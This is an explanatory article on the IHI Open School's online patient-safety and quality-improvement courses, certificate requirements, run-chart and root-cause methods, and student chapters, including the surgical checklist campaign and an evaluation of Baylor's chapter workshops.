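# The IHI Open School: online patient-safety courses and student chapters outside the medical curriculum

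## What is the IHI Open School, and why was it set up outside medical schools?

The IHI Open School is a program of online courses, student chapters and guided projects that teaches patient safety and quality improvement to people training for the health professions. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US nonprofit, launched it in September 2008 for students of medicine, nursing, pharmacy, dentistry and related fields. According to IHI, these students' schools taught little of either subject. Learners have since completed its courses more than nine million times. IHI offered students free accounts until 1 May 2025 and now sells group subscriptions to colleges, universities and residency programs.

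### The two subjects

Patient safety means preventing harm caused by health care itself, such as injury from a wrong drug dose or an infection caught in hospital. Quality improvement means changing how care is organised in small steps and measuring whether results get better. The two overlap, and people in the field often mention them together.

A teaching case from the University of Missouri, which appeared in American Medical News' *Safety on the syllabus* (2010), helps to show the difference between patient safety and quality improvement. An infant died of a medication overdose after a chain of errors that began when a phone call distracted the resident (a doctor in supervised specialty training) who was writing the order. Trainees do patient safety work when they set out the events in order, look for causes in the equipment, staffing and teamwork as well as in the resident's knowledge,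 and ask what would stop it from happening again. The hospital would be doing quality improvement if it then tried a second check on every infant's dose on one ward for a fortnight, counted the wrong doses before and after, and extended the check to other wards if the count fell or tried something else if it didn't.

Quality improvement also covers care that has not yet injured anyone. Relias Media's *IHI program building foundation for more quality-conscious providers* describes how Saranya Kurapati, a medical student at Loyola University of Chicago, reviewed three weeks of records at a student-run free clinic. About 20 of the patients had diabetes, which can lead to the loss of a foot, and none of them had had a foot exam in the past year. Kurapati wrote a short reminder for the clinic's staff and checked the charts again one Saturday. Two of that day's three diabetic patients had received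 a proper exam. Three patients are too few to prove much, and Kurapati admitted that the intervention was less robust than she would have liked. But her project followed the method that IHI teaches as the Plan-Do-Study-Act cycle, which is to measure, change one thing, and measure again.

Both subjects rest on the claim that badly designed systems of care cause much more harm than careless individuals do. The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, made that claim in its 1999 report *To Err Is Human*, which estimated that between 44,000 and 98,000 people died preventable deaths in American health care each year. Sceptics disputed the death toll, though later studies in several other countries found even higher rates of harm, according to the Lucian Leape Institute's *Unmet Needs* (2010). If the claim about systems is right, doctors need to know something about how systems fail and how to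 redesign them. That knowledge comes largely from engineering, psychology and management, and few medical faculty had any training in it.

IHI grew out of the same line of thinking. Donald Berwick, a physician, led a national demonstration project on quality improvement in the late 1980s, and IHI gives 1991 as the year his group officially founded it. It applied manufacturing methods to hospitals, chiefly those of the management theorist W. Edwards Deming. By 2008 it had run two national campaigns to persuade thousands of hospitals to adopt particular safe practices, but it had no authority over what medical schools taught.

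### How American doctors train, and who decides what they learn

American students enter medical school after college and spend four years there. IHI (2010) described the first two years on its blog as mostly lectures with little patient contact, covering the normal body in year one and disease in year two. After a licensing exam and a break of two weeks at most, students move to the hospital wards for clerkships, supervised periods in fields such as surgery or internal medicine. Graduates then spend several more years as residents, treating patients under supervision while they learn a specialty.

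Each medical school designs its own curriculum but needs an accreditor's approval. For schools that grant the M.D., the accreditor is the Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), which the Association of American Medical Colleges and the American Medical Association sponsor. A school without LCME approval cannot receive federal grants for medical education or take part in federal loan programs, and its students cannot sit the national licensing exam or enter accredited residencies. Schools therefore have a strong reason to teach any subject the LCME requires. In 2010 its standards listed eight basic sciences and also called for ethics, culturally competent care and several other subjects, but they did not list patient safety.

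The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits residency programs, acted earlier than the medical schools' accreditor. In 1999 it adopted six competencies for all residents, two of which roughly correspond to quality improvement and patient safety. Experts told American Medical News in 2010 that residency programs were ahead of medical schools in teaching both. That fits the idea that schools teach what accreditors require, but residents also work where errors happen, which may make the subject easier to teach.

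### How much safety the schools taught

The best-known count of medical schools teaching patient safety comes from a 2006 survey, two years before the Open School began. *Patient safety education at U.S. and Canadian medical schools* (Alper, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2009) reports responses from 83 of the 110 schools surveyed, given by the faculty members who ran their internal medicine clerkships. Only 25 percent, or about 21 schools, reported an explicit patient safety curriculum, although 72 percent of respondents agreed that students should learn the subject during medical school. These curricula always included lectures and small-group teaching, more often in the years before students reached the wards.

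Clerkship directors may not know everything their colleagues teach in the first two years, so the survey could have missed some teaching. The LCME got a much higher figure in 2007–08, when two-thirds of the 126 medical schools it asked reported that patient safety figured in at least one required course. The two figures can both be true, because a single lecture in a required course would satisfy the LCME's question without amounting to a curriculum. David Nash, a dean at Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia, estimated that the typical student got one day of formal teaching from an expert in quality and safety in four years. Nash was campaigning for more of this teaching, and his estimate was an impression that nobody had measured, but it suggests how thin the coverage behind the two-thirds figure might have been.

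There was also little published research on teaching patient safety to medical students. For *Patient safety education for undergraduate medical students*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2011) searched English and Chinese databases for studies from 1980 to 2009 and kept seven of 1,481 records. Most of the courses were electives or part of a clinical rotation. New York Medical College gave 572 third-year students four hours within their family medicine clerkship. The longest course, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran to 30 hours, but it was optional and the study covered 18 students. Schools do not publish studies of everything they teach, so other courses may have existed, but a dean looking for a tested model to copy would have found few.

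Some schools did much more. In April 2009 the Open School asked its students and faculty to review their curricula, and it published a selection of the answers as IHI Open School's *Chapter Challenge* (2009). Duke University gave medical students a week-long patient safety course between their first two clerkships and required a quality improvement project. The University of Oslo had compulsory courses on quality. Other schools covered the subject within various clerkships, or in a separate course for nursing students only. The answers came from volunteers at schools where some people were already interested in the subject, so the selection probably makes the average school look better than it was.

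When researchers repeated the clerkship directors' survey in 2012, the share of schools with a formal curriculum had risen but was still under half (Jain, Aiyer and colleagues, *A National Assessment on Patient Safety Curricula in Undergraduate Medical Education*). Most of these figures concern doctors, but the Open School was also for nurses, pharmacists and others, so the surveys document only part of the gap that IHI described.

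### The verdict of *Unmet Needs*

The fullest explanation of why schools taught so little came in a March 2010 report from the Lucian Leape Institute, a think tank within the National Patient Safety Foundation. The institute had convened about 40 medical educators, safety experts, students and patients in Boston in October 2008 and June 2009. The panel concluded that medical schools were not adequately teaching what safe care requires. The missing subjects included systems thinking, problem analysis, communication, teamwork and human factors, the study of how the design of equipment and workplaces leads people into mistakes. The panel described progress as "uneven at best and still non-existent in some schools", although it identified 23 schools that had begun to make the changes it wanted.

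Several obstacles kept patient safety out of the medical curriculum. The timetable was already full of scientific content. Few faculty members could teach safety, and colleagues and department heads often did not value the work of those who could. Textbooks and examinations hardly mentioned it, which gave students the impression that it did not matter much.

The panel gave as much attention to how hospitals treated their students. In national surveys of graduating medical students from 2004 to 2008, between 12.7 and 16.7 percent said that someone had publicly belittled or humiliated them during their training. A student who expects to be humiliated for asking a question is less likely to speak up when a senior doctor orders the wrong dose. Any safety course, online or in a lecture hall, can also achieve less if students then learn on the ward to keep quiet.

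Of the panel's twelve recommendations, the Lucian Leape Institute placed most hope in those directed at accreditors. It wanted the LCME to make patient safety a required part of the curriculum and to define what graduates must be able to do. The panel wanted teaching to start on the first day of medical school, with separate coursework in the first year and safety content in all other subjects after that. It also asked for an annual public survey of how each school was doing. That April, American Medical News wrote that neither accreditor had responded directly to the report.

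*Unmet Needs* presents the consensus of a panel of reformers, who carried out no new survey of schools. IHI also had close ties to the work, since Berwick, then its president, and one of its senior vice presidents belonged to the Leape Institute. Those ties matter most where the report praises the Open School and treats its rapid growth as a sign of students' strong interest in patient safety. The report's central complaint has firmer support, because the clerkship directors had described much the same gap in 2006.

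### The launch in September 2008

IHI opened the Open School on 15 September 2008, a few weeks before the report's panel first met. The school's ultimate goal included every student entering the health care workforce, according to *Get Involved*, a page for students at the MGH Institute of Health Professions, a Boston graduate school.

IHI set up the Open School outside medical schools to reach students faster. Jill Duncan, the nurse who directed the program, told O'Reilly (2009), in *Medical students taking free online courses in quality, safety*, that many universities had started to teach the subject, but "change is slow in academic medicine." Elsewhere she said that many institutions taught improvement and safety in a very limited way, and some not at all, so IHI wanted to take the material directly to students. Pracilio (2009), in *1st Annual IHI Open School Chapter Congress*, also wrote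 that IHI acted because schools did not typically offer these subjects, even as electives. *IHI Open School for Health Professions* (2009), the program's pitch to students, said that most schools "barely touch on these topics" and that the Open School was there to fill the gap.

Offering courses directly to students let IHI avoid most of the obstacles on the panel's list. No dean had to free up lecture hours, no school had to find a qualified teacher, and no accreditor had to change a standard. But it also meant that nobody was required to take the courses. The IHI Open School team later compared the first months to building a startup. They recalled doubting whether busy students would take on another commitment, whether faculty would accept the idea, and whether students of different professions would find ways to work together.

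The first of the program's three parts was a set of online courses that students could take at any time. Six introductory courses were ready by May 2009. They covered how to set goals, collect data and change a system of care, how teamwork and communication can reduce harm, and how the design of equipment, signs and labels affects care. IHI's staff developed them in consultation with leading American specialists. To accompany the courses, IHI borrowed nine case studies of real errors and near misses from an online journal of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body. The cases included medication errors, non-sterile procedures and a resuscitation team that got lost (AHRQ, 2010).

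The second part was the chapters, local groups usually led by students with a faculty adviser. Chapter representatives first met together in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in January 2009. The third part was an improvement project in a clinical setting, which students had to carry out to earn an advanced certificate. IHI later added a course to guide them through the project. Hamad Medical Corporation's *CME IHI Course Catalog* lists this course as a guide to the "Quality Improvement Practicum".

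IHI still meant to involve the medical schools. Duncan hoped that faculty would work the material into their own teaching, and four North American medical schools had used some of it by the spring of 2009. Chapters also pressed for more coverage of safety in the curriculum. But outside help can also make it easier for schools to tolerate gaps in their own teaching. Vineet Arora, an assistant dean at the University of Chicago's medical school who advised its chapter, told O'Reilly that the program "takes the edge off of us a little bit", but also that it inspired the faculty to think about their next steps.

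Did the Open School push schools to teach safety themselves, or did it let them put off doing so? The answer also matters for AI safety fellowships, which are extracurricular reading groups, courses and research placements where many students now learn about the risks of advanced AI.

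## What do the courses teach, and what does a certificate require?

The Open School's main qualification is the Basic Certificate in Quality and Safety, which learners earn by finishing 13 introductory courses. IHI puts the total at 17.75 hours, about twice the expert teaching that David Nash guessed a typical medical student got in four years.

### The 13 courses

Five courses, QI 101 to QI 105, deal with quality improvement. IHI's *QI 101* explains why health systems need it. Learners should then be able to list the six aims that the Institute of Medicine set for care in 2001: safe, effective, patient-centred, timely, efficient and equitable. They also practise using Deming's four-part framework for understanding an organisation, which covers systems, variation, psychology and how people come to know things. QI 102, 103 and 104 teach learners how to set an aim, test a change on a small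 scale, collect data and read the results off a chart. QI 105 covers managing a project to completion and working with other professions, according to IHI's *Course Catalog*.

Another five courses, PS 101 to PS 105, cover patient safety. They do not include intermediate courses such as IHI's *PS 202*, on safety across a whole health system. PS 101 introduces the idea of a safety culture, in which staff can report small problems without fear of blame. PS 102 explains how errors turn into harm, using the Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and a patient is harmed only when the holes in all the slices line up. In the Missouri overdose case, the distracted resident's order was one hole, and the dose could reach the infant only because later safeguards also failed.

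IHI also wants learners to recognise four kinds of unsafe act that the psychologist James Reason described. A nurse who reaches for the wrong vial has made a slip, and one who forgets to give a dose has had a lapse. A doctor who carries out the wrong plan, perhaps because of a wrong diagnosis, has made a mistake. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, such as skipping a check to save time. The four types need different remedies, since more training may prevent mistakes but does little about slips, which skilled people make too.

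PS 103 is about designing work so that errors are harder to make. A forcing function, for instance, makes the wrong action impossible, as when the connector on a feeding tube doesn't fit an intravenous line. PS 104 covers teamwork and handovers, including SBAR, a fixed order for reporting on a patient (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). After PS 105, a learner should know what to do when something has gone wrong, including when to apologise to the patient and how to support the staff involved.

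The last three courses are broader. TA 101 introduces the Triple Aim, IHI's term for pursuing better population health, better experiences for patients and lower costs per person at the same time. IHI's *PFC 101* covers person- and family-centred care. By the end, learners should be able to explain why treating patients as partners can improve their health, and to name at least four skills for doing so. IHI's *L 101* is about leading without a senior post. Learners work through the case of a hospital with an infection problem and study how to persuade different kinds of colleague.

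### Lessons, tests and revisions

Learners take the courses at their own pace, in English, Spanish or Portuguese. Most courses have three lessons. Madigosky, Deitz and Fink (2017) write in the *IHI Open School Faculty Guide* that a lesson takes 15 to 45 minutes and that its test usually has five or six multiple-choice questions. To complete a course, a learner must score at least 75 percent. If that applies to each test separately, a learner can get only one question wrong on a test of that length.

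The courses use text, videos, case studies and exercises, followed by a test. In IHI's *QI 104*, learners practise drawing a chart for a hospital that wants to shorten its waiting times. In IHI's *QI 102*, they start their own improvement project, which can be as modest as improving their tennis game. Since a software upgrade in 2023, IHI has told learners to play every recording to the end, scroll to the bottom of each page and open every link, because otherwise the course may not register as complete. Learners must also fill in a brief survey for each course to get its certificate, according to IHI's *Open School Courses*.

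IHI revises the courses often. In July 2025 it updated seven of the 13 (QI 102, QI 105, TA 101 and all the patient safety courses except PS 103), and QI 105 again that November. IHI (2026) has scheduled updates to all 13, with the quality improvement courses due on 14–18 December 2026 and the other eight on 4–8 January 2027. Anyone partway through a course when it is updated may have to start it again. In June 2026 IHI also added courses on adapting care to a patient's circumstances and on climate and health to some group subscriptions, but these are not part of the certificate.

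The course numbers have also changed over the years. In an older catalogue from Hamad Medical Corporation, which runs public hospitals in Qatar, QI 104 covered the life cycle of a project and QI 106 covered run charts. The "QI 104" assigned in a study from the program's early years may therefore have covered quite different material.

### The Model for Improvement

The quality improvement courses centre on the Model for Improvement, developed by the consulting group Associates in Process Improvement. A team starts by asking what it wants to accomplish, how it will know whether a change is an improvement, and which changes might lead to improvement. It then tests its ideas in Plan-Do-Study-Act cycles.

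In a hypothetical hospital ward, patients sometimes go home with an out-of-date list of medicines because nobody has compared the list with what the doctors changed during the stay. The team answers the first question with an aim statement, which says how good the result should be, for whom, and by when. An example is "By 30 June, a pharmacist will check the medication lists of 80 percent of our patients before they go home." "We will improve medication safety" is too vague, because nobody could ever show that the team had missed it.

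For the second question the team needs measures, and IHI teaches three kinds:

- An outcome measure tracks what happens to patients, such as the share who take a wrong dose in the week after they leave.
- A process measure tracks whether staff are doing what the team intended, here the share of patients whose list a pharmacist checked.
- A balancing measure tracks whether the change is causing trouble somewhere else. On this ward it might be the number of hours that patients wait to go home.

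IHI (2017) also asks for an operational definition of each measure, so that everyone counts the same way. For example, the team has to decide beforehand whether a list that a pharmacist checked on Monday still counts as checked if a doctor adds a drug on Tuesday.

The third question calls for ideas. Suppose the team decides that a pharmacist should join the morning round, when doctors choose which patients go home. In the Plan step, the team predicts what will happen and decides who will collect the data. In the Do step, it tries the change and records the results, along with anything unexpected. In the Study step, it compares the results with its prediction. In the Act step, it keeps the change, alters it or drops it, and plans the next cycle.

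IHI recommends starting with a cycle of one provider, one patient and one encounter, then multiplying the number of encounters by five each time the team scales up. The pharmacist might try the new routine for one patient, then for 5, 25 and 125. How fast to scale up depends on how confident the team is and on what would happen if the idea turned out to be bad. The team should also vary the conditions, for example by trying a weekend, when a different pharmacist is on duty. A disappointing result doesn't always mean the idea is bad, since staff may have strayed from the plan or collected the data badly. This is one reason IHI's *QI Essentials Toolkit* (2017) advises keeping a file of every cycle.

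### Reading a run chart

Teams plot their measures on a run chart, a graph of results in time order with a horizontal line at the median (the middle value). Perla, Provost and Murray (2011), in *The run chart*, show why the order matters. They compare three hospital units where a task's average time fell from 70 minutes before a change to 30 minutes after it. A standard significance test gives the same impressive result for all three. But the weekly plots show a lasting improvement in only one unit. In another, times were already falling before the change, and in the third, the gain didn't last.

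Here are 18 weeks of made-up results for the invented ward. The pharmacist joined the round at the start of week 13.

| Period | Share of discharged patients whose list a pharmacist checked, week by week (percent) |
|---|---|
| Weeks 1–12, before the change | 52, 48, 61, 57, 50, 55, 63, 59, 66, 47, 62, 54 |
| Weeks 13–18, after the change | 60, 68, 64, 73, 70, 75 |

The team first needs a baseline. The Academic Pediatric Association's *Hands On SPC* (2026), a set of teaching slides, recommends at least 10 data points, and the ward has 12. In order, they are 47, 48, 50, 52, 54, 55, 57, 59, 61, 62, 63 and 66. The two middle values are 55 and 57, so the median is 56 percent. The baseline weeks fall above and below the median without any long run on one side, so the team can freeze it, extending the line at 56 into the later weeks without recalculating. Including the new results would raise the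 median and hide part of the change.

Under the shift rule, six or more consecutive points on the same side of the median indicate a cause other than chance. A point exactly on the median counts for neither side. Weeks 13 to 18 are all above the median of 56, so the ward's data show a shift.

The reason for choosing six is a matter of coin tosses. If the change had made no difference, each new week would have an even chance of falling above or below the median. The chance that six given weeks all fall above it is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. The chance that all six fall below it is the same. Together:

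2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32 ≈ 3.1 percent

With five points the figure would be 6.3 percent, which is over the conventional 5 percent threshold that Perla and colleagues use.

The 3 percent figure applies to six weeks that the team picked in advance, as it did here by looking at the weeks after the change. A team that searches a long chart for any run of six is much more likely to find one by chance. In 20 coin tosses, a run of at least six turns up about 24 percent of the time, and a run of eight about 5 percent. That supports the advice in *Run Chart Rules* to require eight points once a chart has more than 20. The 3 percent figure also treats the median as exact, although the ward estimated it from only 12 weeks. Allowing for that raises the chance of a false alarm to between 5 and 10 percent.

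QI 104 teaches four rules in all. In the version that Perla and colleagues give, the other three signals are five or more points in a row that all rise or all fall, a line that crosses the median too often or too seldom, and a single point so extreme that everyone agrees it is odd. These rules may not detect every problem. When Perla and colleagues plotted the share of medications that staff had failed to reconcile, the run chart showed no signal, but a control chart, which has calculated upper and lower limits, showed unusual variation in the same data.

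A shift also doesn't show what caused it. If the hospital hired a second pharmacist in week 13, that might explain the rise better than the morning round does. IHI's *How to Improve* says a team should establish that a change caused the result before making it permanent. That is hard with one ward and no comparison group, though the evidence gets stronger if the rise recurs on other wards that adopt the round at different times. The ward has so far improved only a process measure. It hasn't reached its 80 percent target, and its staff don't yet know whether fewer patients are taking the wrong dose.

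### Root cause analysis

Run charts suit events that happen every week. To learn from a single serious accident, hospitals usually use root cause analysis. IHI teaches it in PS 201 under the name RCA², short for Root Cause Analyses and Actions. PS 201 isn't among the 13 courses required for the Basic Certificate, so a learner can earn the certificate without studying the method.

Suppose a patient from the invented ward goes home, takes a double dose of a blood thinner and nearly bleeds to death. The list had shown the drug twice, under its brand name and its generic name. The hospital first decides whether to give the event a full review. It considers the risk the event reveals as well as the harm done, so near misses can qualify too. It then picks a team, which interviews the people involved and draws a flowchart of what happened. The team uses these to write causal statements, which link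 a condition to its effect. One might be that the software accepts two names for one drug, which makes duplicate entries more likely, and that this led to the double dose. IHI expects the team to do this work within 45 days of the event.

The second A in the name stands for actions, and the analysis is worth little without them. The team addresses its recommendations to people with the authority to carry them out. Telling doctors to be more careful would be easy but weak, because the next tired doctor will face the same screen. Having the software block duplicates would be a forcing function, which PS 103 covers. The team can then use the Model for Improvement again to test whether the new software works without causing other errors.

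### The Practicum

Learners who want to use the method on a real problem can take the Quality Improvement Practicum, the program's guided project. Each learner joins or forms a team and finds a faculty adviser and a sponsor in a health system.

The team begins with a charter, a short document that commits it to a problem and an aim. IHI's *Charter Form* follows the three questions of the Model for Improvement. It has separate spaces for the problem, the reason for tackling it and the expected benefits. A note instructs students not to describe how they will make the improvement until the last question, where they list their first ideas for changes, the likely barriers and the people whose support they need.

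The team next draws a driver diagram, which breaks the aim into the factors that affect it and then into changes to try. For the invented ward, the aim of checking 80 percent of lists would sit on the left. The drivers in the middle might include how early the pharmacist hears that a patient is leaving, and the ideas on the right might include joining the morning round. The diagram shows the team's theory, so a colleague who thinks the real obstacle is weekend staffing can say so before anyone has spent a month on the wrong idea. The team then runs its test cycles and plots the results on run charts.

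Some schools have made the Practicum part of their teaching. At the University of Stirling in Scotland, more than 600 nursing students had completed improvement projects by 2017, according to Madigosky and colleagues. A teaching fellow there told them that early setbacks discouraged some students, but many were very positive by the end. Frontier Nursing University used the Practicum to support students through their first projects in local hospitals and rural clinics. Both accounts come from teachers who had chosen the program, and IHI published them in a guide meant to encourage others to use it.

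It isn't clear how much of the Practicum remains. IHI's undated page *Start Improving Care Anytime, Anywhere* lists it among project-based courses with coaching, but no entry in IHI's course catalogue describes the student guide.

### What the certificate says about skill

When students could still take the courses free, IHI said their certificates only acknowledged participation, and it issued no transcripts. IHI now also calls the 13 courses a micro-credential, which it says shows employers that the holder has "proficiency" in the subject.

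The older description fits the tests better. A learner who passes has worked through the material and can recognise correct answers about it, such as which of four measures is a balancing measure. That has some value, because a hospital team works faster if everyone already knows what a run chart is. Many of the courses' stated objectives also require learners only to list, describe or explain something. Others require more, such as the first objective of QI 104, which is to draw a run chart. A multiple-choice question can test only whether someone can read one.

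The harder parts of improvement work come up only on a real ward, where someone has to persuade busy nurses to record data for 18 weeks, notice when a new colleague starts counting "checked" lists differently, and give up a favourite idea when the results don't improve. In IHI's own guide, Madigosky and colleagues similarly write that project work is necessary to master the skills, and they cite a scale of five levels of competence (novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert). On that view, "proficiency" seems too strong a word for what 18 hours of online lessons can teach.

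A finished Practicum project is better evidence, because a supervisor can inspect the charter, the test cycles and the charts. But a team produces them, so they may be of little use for judging any one member. A good student's chart can also show no improvement because the ward lost its pharmacist halfway through the project.

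## What did the student chapters do?

Chapters gave students colleagues to practise with and access to the local hospital, which an online course could not provide. Most recorded activities were talks and workshops, but some chapters ran projects on hospital wards, and one group of students launched an international campaign on surgical safety.

### Starting a chapter

IHI gave new chapters a toolkit with a checklist for getting started and a survey of what potential members wanted. A student would typically email classmates, hold a first meeting using IHI's suggested activities, divide up the jobs and recruit a faculty adviser. The group then looked for speakers and for contacts in the hospital's quality department. IHI also kept a list of experts willing to mentor. At the University of Nottingham, members began by helping with clinical audits, which compare actual care with a standard,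 before designing their own projects.

It helps a chapter to have an adviser with authority in the hospital, because students have none. Medical and nursing students founded Duke University's chapter in January 2009, and its early advisers included the chief patient safety officer of Duke's health system. The chapter had more than 600 members by 2019, according to Duke IHI Open School Chapter's *Mission & History*. But membership was free to any Duke student and began with signing up to a mailing list, so many members may have taken little part in the chapter's work.

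IHI wanted chapters to mix professions, because doctors, nurses and pharmacists train separately and then have to work together. But the University of Chicago's chapter, one of the earliest, consisted mainly of medical students until 2010, when it began to bring in health administration students, as IHI Open School's *Dealing with Culture Shock* (2010) describes. For a case competition that autumn, IHI required each team of 2 to 12 people to represent at least two professions. The teams had two weeks to work out how a 29-year-old woman who had been living independently ended up in a nursing home, and to design a project that might prevent the same harm to other patients.

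The chapters held their first joint meeting, the Chapter Congress, on 10 January 2009. Speakers included Donald Berwick and Lucian Leape, the Harvard safety expert after whom the Lucian Leape Institute is named. Pracilio, who attended for the chapter at Thomas Jefferson University, described teamwork exercises and brainstorming sessions throughout the day. One idea students proposed there became the chapters' best-known campaign.

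### Talks and rehearsals

Some chapter meetings were ordinary lectures. In March 2014, a vice dean at the University of California, San Francisco, told the chapter there how doctors can diagnose out of habit, much as people drive a familiar route without remembering the journey (*Patient Safety*, Synapse, 2014).

Other meetings would have been harder to put online. IHI Open School's *The Task Is Upon You* (2009) describes one at the University of Michigan in November 2009, where the engineer John Gosbee asked students to save his life with an EpiPen, an injector for severe allergic reactions. They had to read the instructions and give the dose while holding their breath. PS 103 covers the same point about design, but the Michigan students experienced for themselves how hard instructions are to follow under pressure.

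In October 2010, the University of Colorado Denver's chapter role-played a real case in which staff had removed a chest tube from the wrong patient after several communication failures. About 20 students and faculty played the people involved, and another 20 or so watched and joined the discussion. Two safety leaders from the local children's hospital ran the session. The group argued over who was responsible, whether the parents had heard the whole story, and whether the hospital still had to discuss the error once the child was safely home. The online courses also cover these questions, but learners can pass the tests without defending an answer to anyone.

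Students could also learn quickly by leading a chapter. Ariadne DeSimone, a medical student at Emory University in Atlanta, had never heard of IHI when she saw an email in spring 2014 seeking people to run the chapter there. Within a week she was its director of education. Over the next several weeks she took all 16 online courses then available, and that summer she proposed a half-day training session for students from across the university.

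*Interdisciplinary Skills Labs for Quality Improvement*, DeSimone's article in PSQH, describes a training day run by the Emory chapter. More than 100 students asked to attend. The chapter accepted 50, ten each from medicine, public health, nursing, allied health and business, and divided them into mixed teams. On 8 November 2014 they discussed cases of error, wrote aim statements and went through a Plan-Do-Study-Act cycle as a team exercise. IHI helped to pay for the food. The only result DeSimone gave is that all 50 students wanted a second training day, though she thought the results proved that the model works. Two sessions the following spring drew just over 20 students each. Even so, more than 100 requests for a Saturday class that earned no credit suggest that Emory's students wanted more of this teaching than they were getting.

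### "Check a Box. Save a Life."

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is a single page of 19 steps, such as confirming the patient's allergies and counting the sponges. Eight hospitals around the world tested it in 2007 and 2008. Serious complications fell from 11 to 7 percent of patients, and deaths from 1.5 to 0.8 percent.

At the Chapter Congress, Andy Carson-Stevens of Cardiff University and Rachel Fesperman of the University of North Carolina proposed that medical students help spread the checklist. Students already spend weeks in operating rooms during their surgery clerkships. That month, IHI Open School's *Not Just Great Ideas* (2009) explained that they could memorise the checklist, note whether the surgical team followed it, and collect data on what happened to patients. In October 2009, seven students spent a week at IHI's offices planning the campaign, which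 opened on 22 October with a webcast by Berwick and Atul Gawande, a surgeon closely involved in developing the checklist.

According to Dan Henderson's *Medical Student Recounts Experience as AMSA Health Justice Fellow* (2011), the launch reached 1,400 students in 11 countries, and students at about three dozen campuses then started their own initiatives. Henderson, a University of Connecticut student, was one of the seven organisers. His best example is the University of Illinois at Chicago, where a second-year student got the checklist adopted across the hospital system and built into its electronic records.

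The campaign's slogan came from a calculation that one student who used the checklist throughout a surgery clerkship would, on average, save one life. In the eight hospitals the death rate fell by 0.7 percentage points:

1 ÷ 0.007 ≈ 143 operations for each death avoided

So the claim holds if a student attends about 143 operations, none of those operations would otherwise have had a checklist, and the student's hospital would benefit as much as the eight in the trial. The last condition is doubtful for American students, because deaths fell most in the hospitals with the fewest resources. A student also can't make a surgical team use a checklist just by knowing it.

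Henderson concluded that the campaign had probably saved lives. The Illinois adoption makes that plausible, but he gave no figures for complications or deaths at any campus. The original proposal, however, had been for large numbers of students to collect data.

### Projects in hospitals

Georgetown University's chapter had 70 students in November 2011, when IHI's community manager, Jessica Perlo, visited. Many of them were working on eight projects at the university's hospital, including ones on hand washing, preventing blood clots, and handing over patients between doctors. A resident had founded the chapter, and two health administration students led it.

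One team wanted to reduce bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes placed in large veins to deliver drugs. The students used an IHI tool to find two hospitals that resembled Georgetown's but had low infection rates, and arranged regular calls to learn what those hospitals did differently. They then went to Georgetown's hospital leaders, who suggested units for a trial. When Perlo visited, the team was extending its changes to more units after what she called initial success. Her account, in IHI Open School's *Wearing My IHI Blue Shirt Every Day* (2011), contains no infection rates. Some of the other projects had barely begun.

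The Georgetown project shows most clearly what a chapter could add. A student taking QI 102 alone can write an aim and plan a test, but is unlikely to reach two other hospitals by telephone or persuade managers to open a ward. Chicago's chapter also helped design a quality and safety track for the university's medical students.

### The Baylor workshops

Baylor College of Medicine in Houston produced the most detailed study of a chapter's teaching. Between 2015 and 2018, its chapter held 13 workshops on five topics, at lunchtime or in the evening, open to anyone. *Efficacy of quality improvement and patient safety workshops for students* (Shah, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) compared what students knew and felt before and after each workshop.

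Ten student leaders wrote the material, drawing partly on the Open School's courses, and faculty experts checked it. Each workshop began with a short lecture, followed by practice and a group discussion. For process mapping, which means drawing each step of a task to see where time or information gets lost, students interviewed staff in a county hospital's emergency department. For root cause analysis, they worked backwards from a medical error in a written case. Most workshops took an hour, and the longest took two.

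The workshops had 209 attendances, an average of 16 each, and 185 complete surveys. Only 19.5 percent of the learners surveyed had received formal instruction in the topic before, partly because Baylor's required patient safety course came in the second year and first-year students accounted for 133 of the attendances. Third- and fourth-year students, who work on the wards, accounted for only four attendances.

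| Workshop | Attendances | Correct answers before (percent) | Correct answers after (percent) | Average rise in confidence (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause analysis | 31 | 26 | 96 | 1.65 |
| Patient handoffs | 67 | 80 | 91 | 2.24 |
| Process mapping | 41 | 43 | 96 | 2.07 |
| Plan-Do-Study-Act cycles | 39 | 48 | 85 | 2.16 |
| Evidence-based medicine | 31 | 18 | 88 | 0.90 |

Knowledge rose significantly in every topic except patient handoffs, where most students already knew the answers. Students' ratings of their ability to teach the skill to a classmate rose by an average of 1.96 points, but their stated likelihood of pursuing improvement projects in their careers rose by only 0.45.

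These are large gains for an hour or two of teaching, but the study's design makes them hard to interpret. The students were volunteers, who probably already cared about the subject, and there was no control group. They filled in the second survey at the end of the workshop, so the results can't show what anyone remembered a month later. Each knowledge test had only one to three questions, and the surveys before and after mirrored each other, so students knew what to listen for. The chapter's leaders wrote the questions themselves, and nobody validated them independently.

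Shah and colleagues used one-tailed statistical tests, assuming that teaching could only help or make no difference. This halves the p-value, the probability of seeing a gain at least this large by chance if the workshop had no effect. Doubling the p-values doesn't change which results in the table are significant, since the handoffs result already wasn't and the others stay far below the usual 5 percent threshold.

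The confidence scores are a bigger worry, because confidence rose most in the handoffs workshop, where knowledge improved least, and least in evidence-based medicine, where correct answers went from 18 to 88 percent. The other three topics fit the same inverse pattern. Five topics and a handful of questions are too few to establish a rule, and Shah and colleagues suggest that students felt less sure of the more complex skills. Still, treating a student's confidence as a measure of skill would be a mistake. The study reports confidence under the heading of behaviour, although no one observed the students doing these tasks with patients.

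The workshops took little time to run. Student leaders spent 8 to 12 hours preparing and holding a new one, but needed less than two hours to prepare a repeat. Faculty spent two to four hours on a new workshop and one or two on a repeat. A school with few teachers trained in safety could probably run them, provided it always had students willing to do the rest of the work.

### How many chapters lasted?

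The network grew quickly. IHI had more than 78 chapters in 10 countries in January 2009 and chapters at 122 schools in 12 countries later that year. It had more than 250 chapters in 35 countries by September 2010, 461 in 54 countries in 2012, and more than 830 by 2017. Harvard Macy Institute's *IHI Open School releases new guide on integrating quality and safety* gives a total of over 850.

At least some of these figures probably include chapters that had stopped meeting. IHI described its 2010 total as the number of chapters started, and a student group can disband without telling anyone. On a campus directory, IHI UMN's *The Institute for Healthcare Improvement Open School University of Minnesota Chapter* lists five officers, 12 members and no events. The chapter may not announce its meetings there, but it would add one to a count of registered groups, just as Georgetown's chapter would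 with its eight projects.

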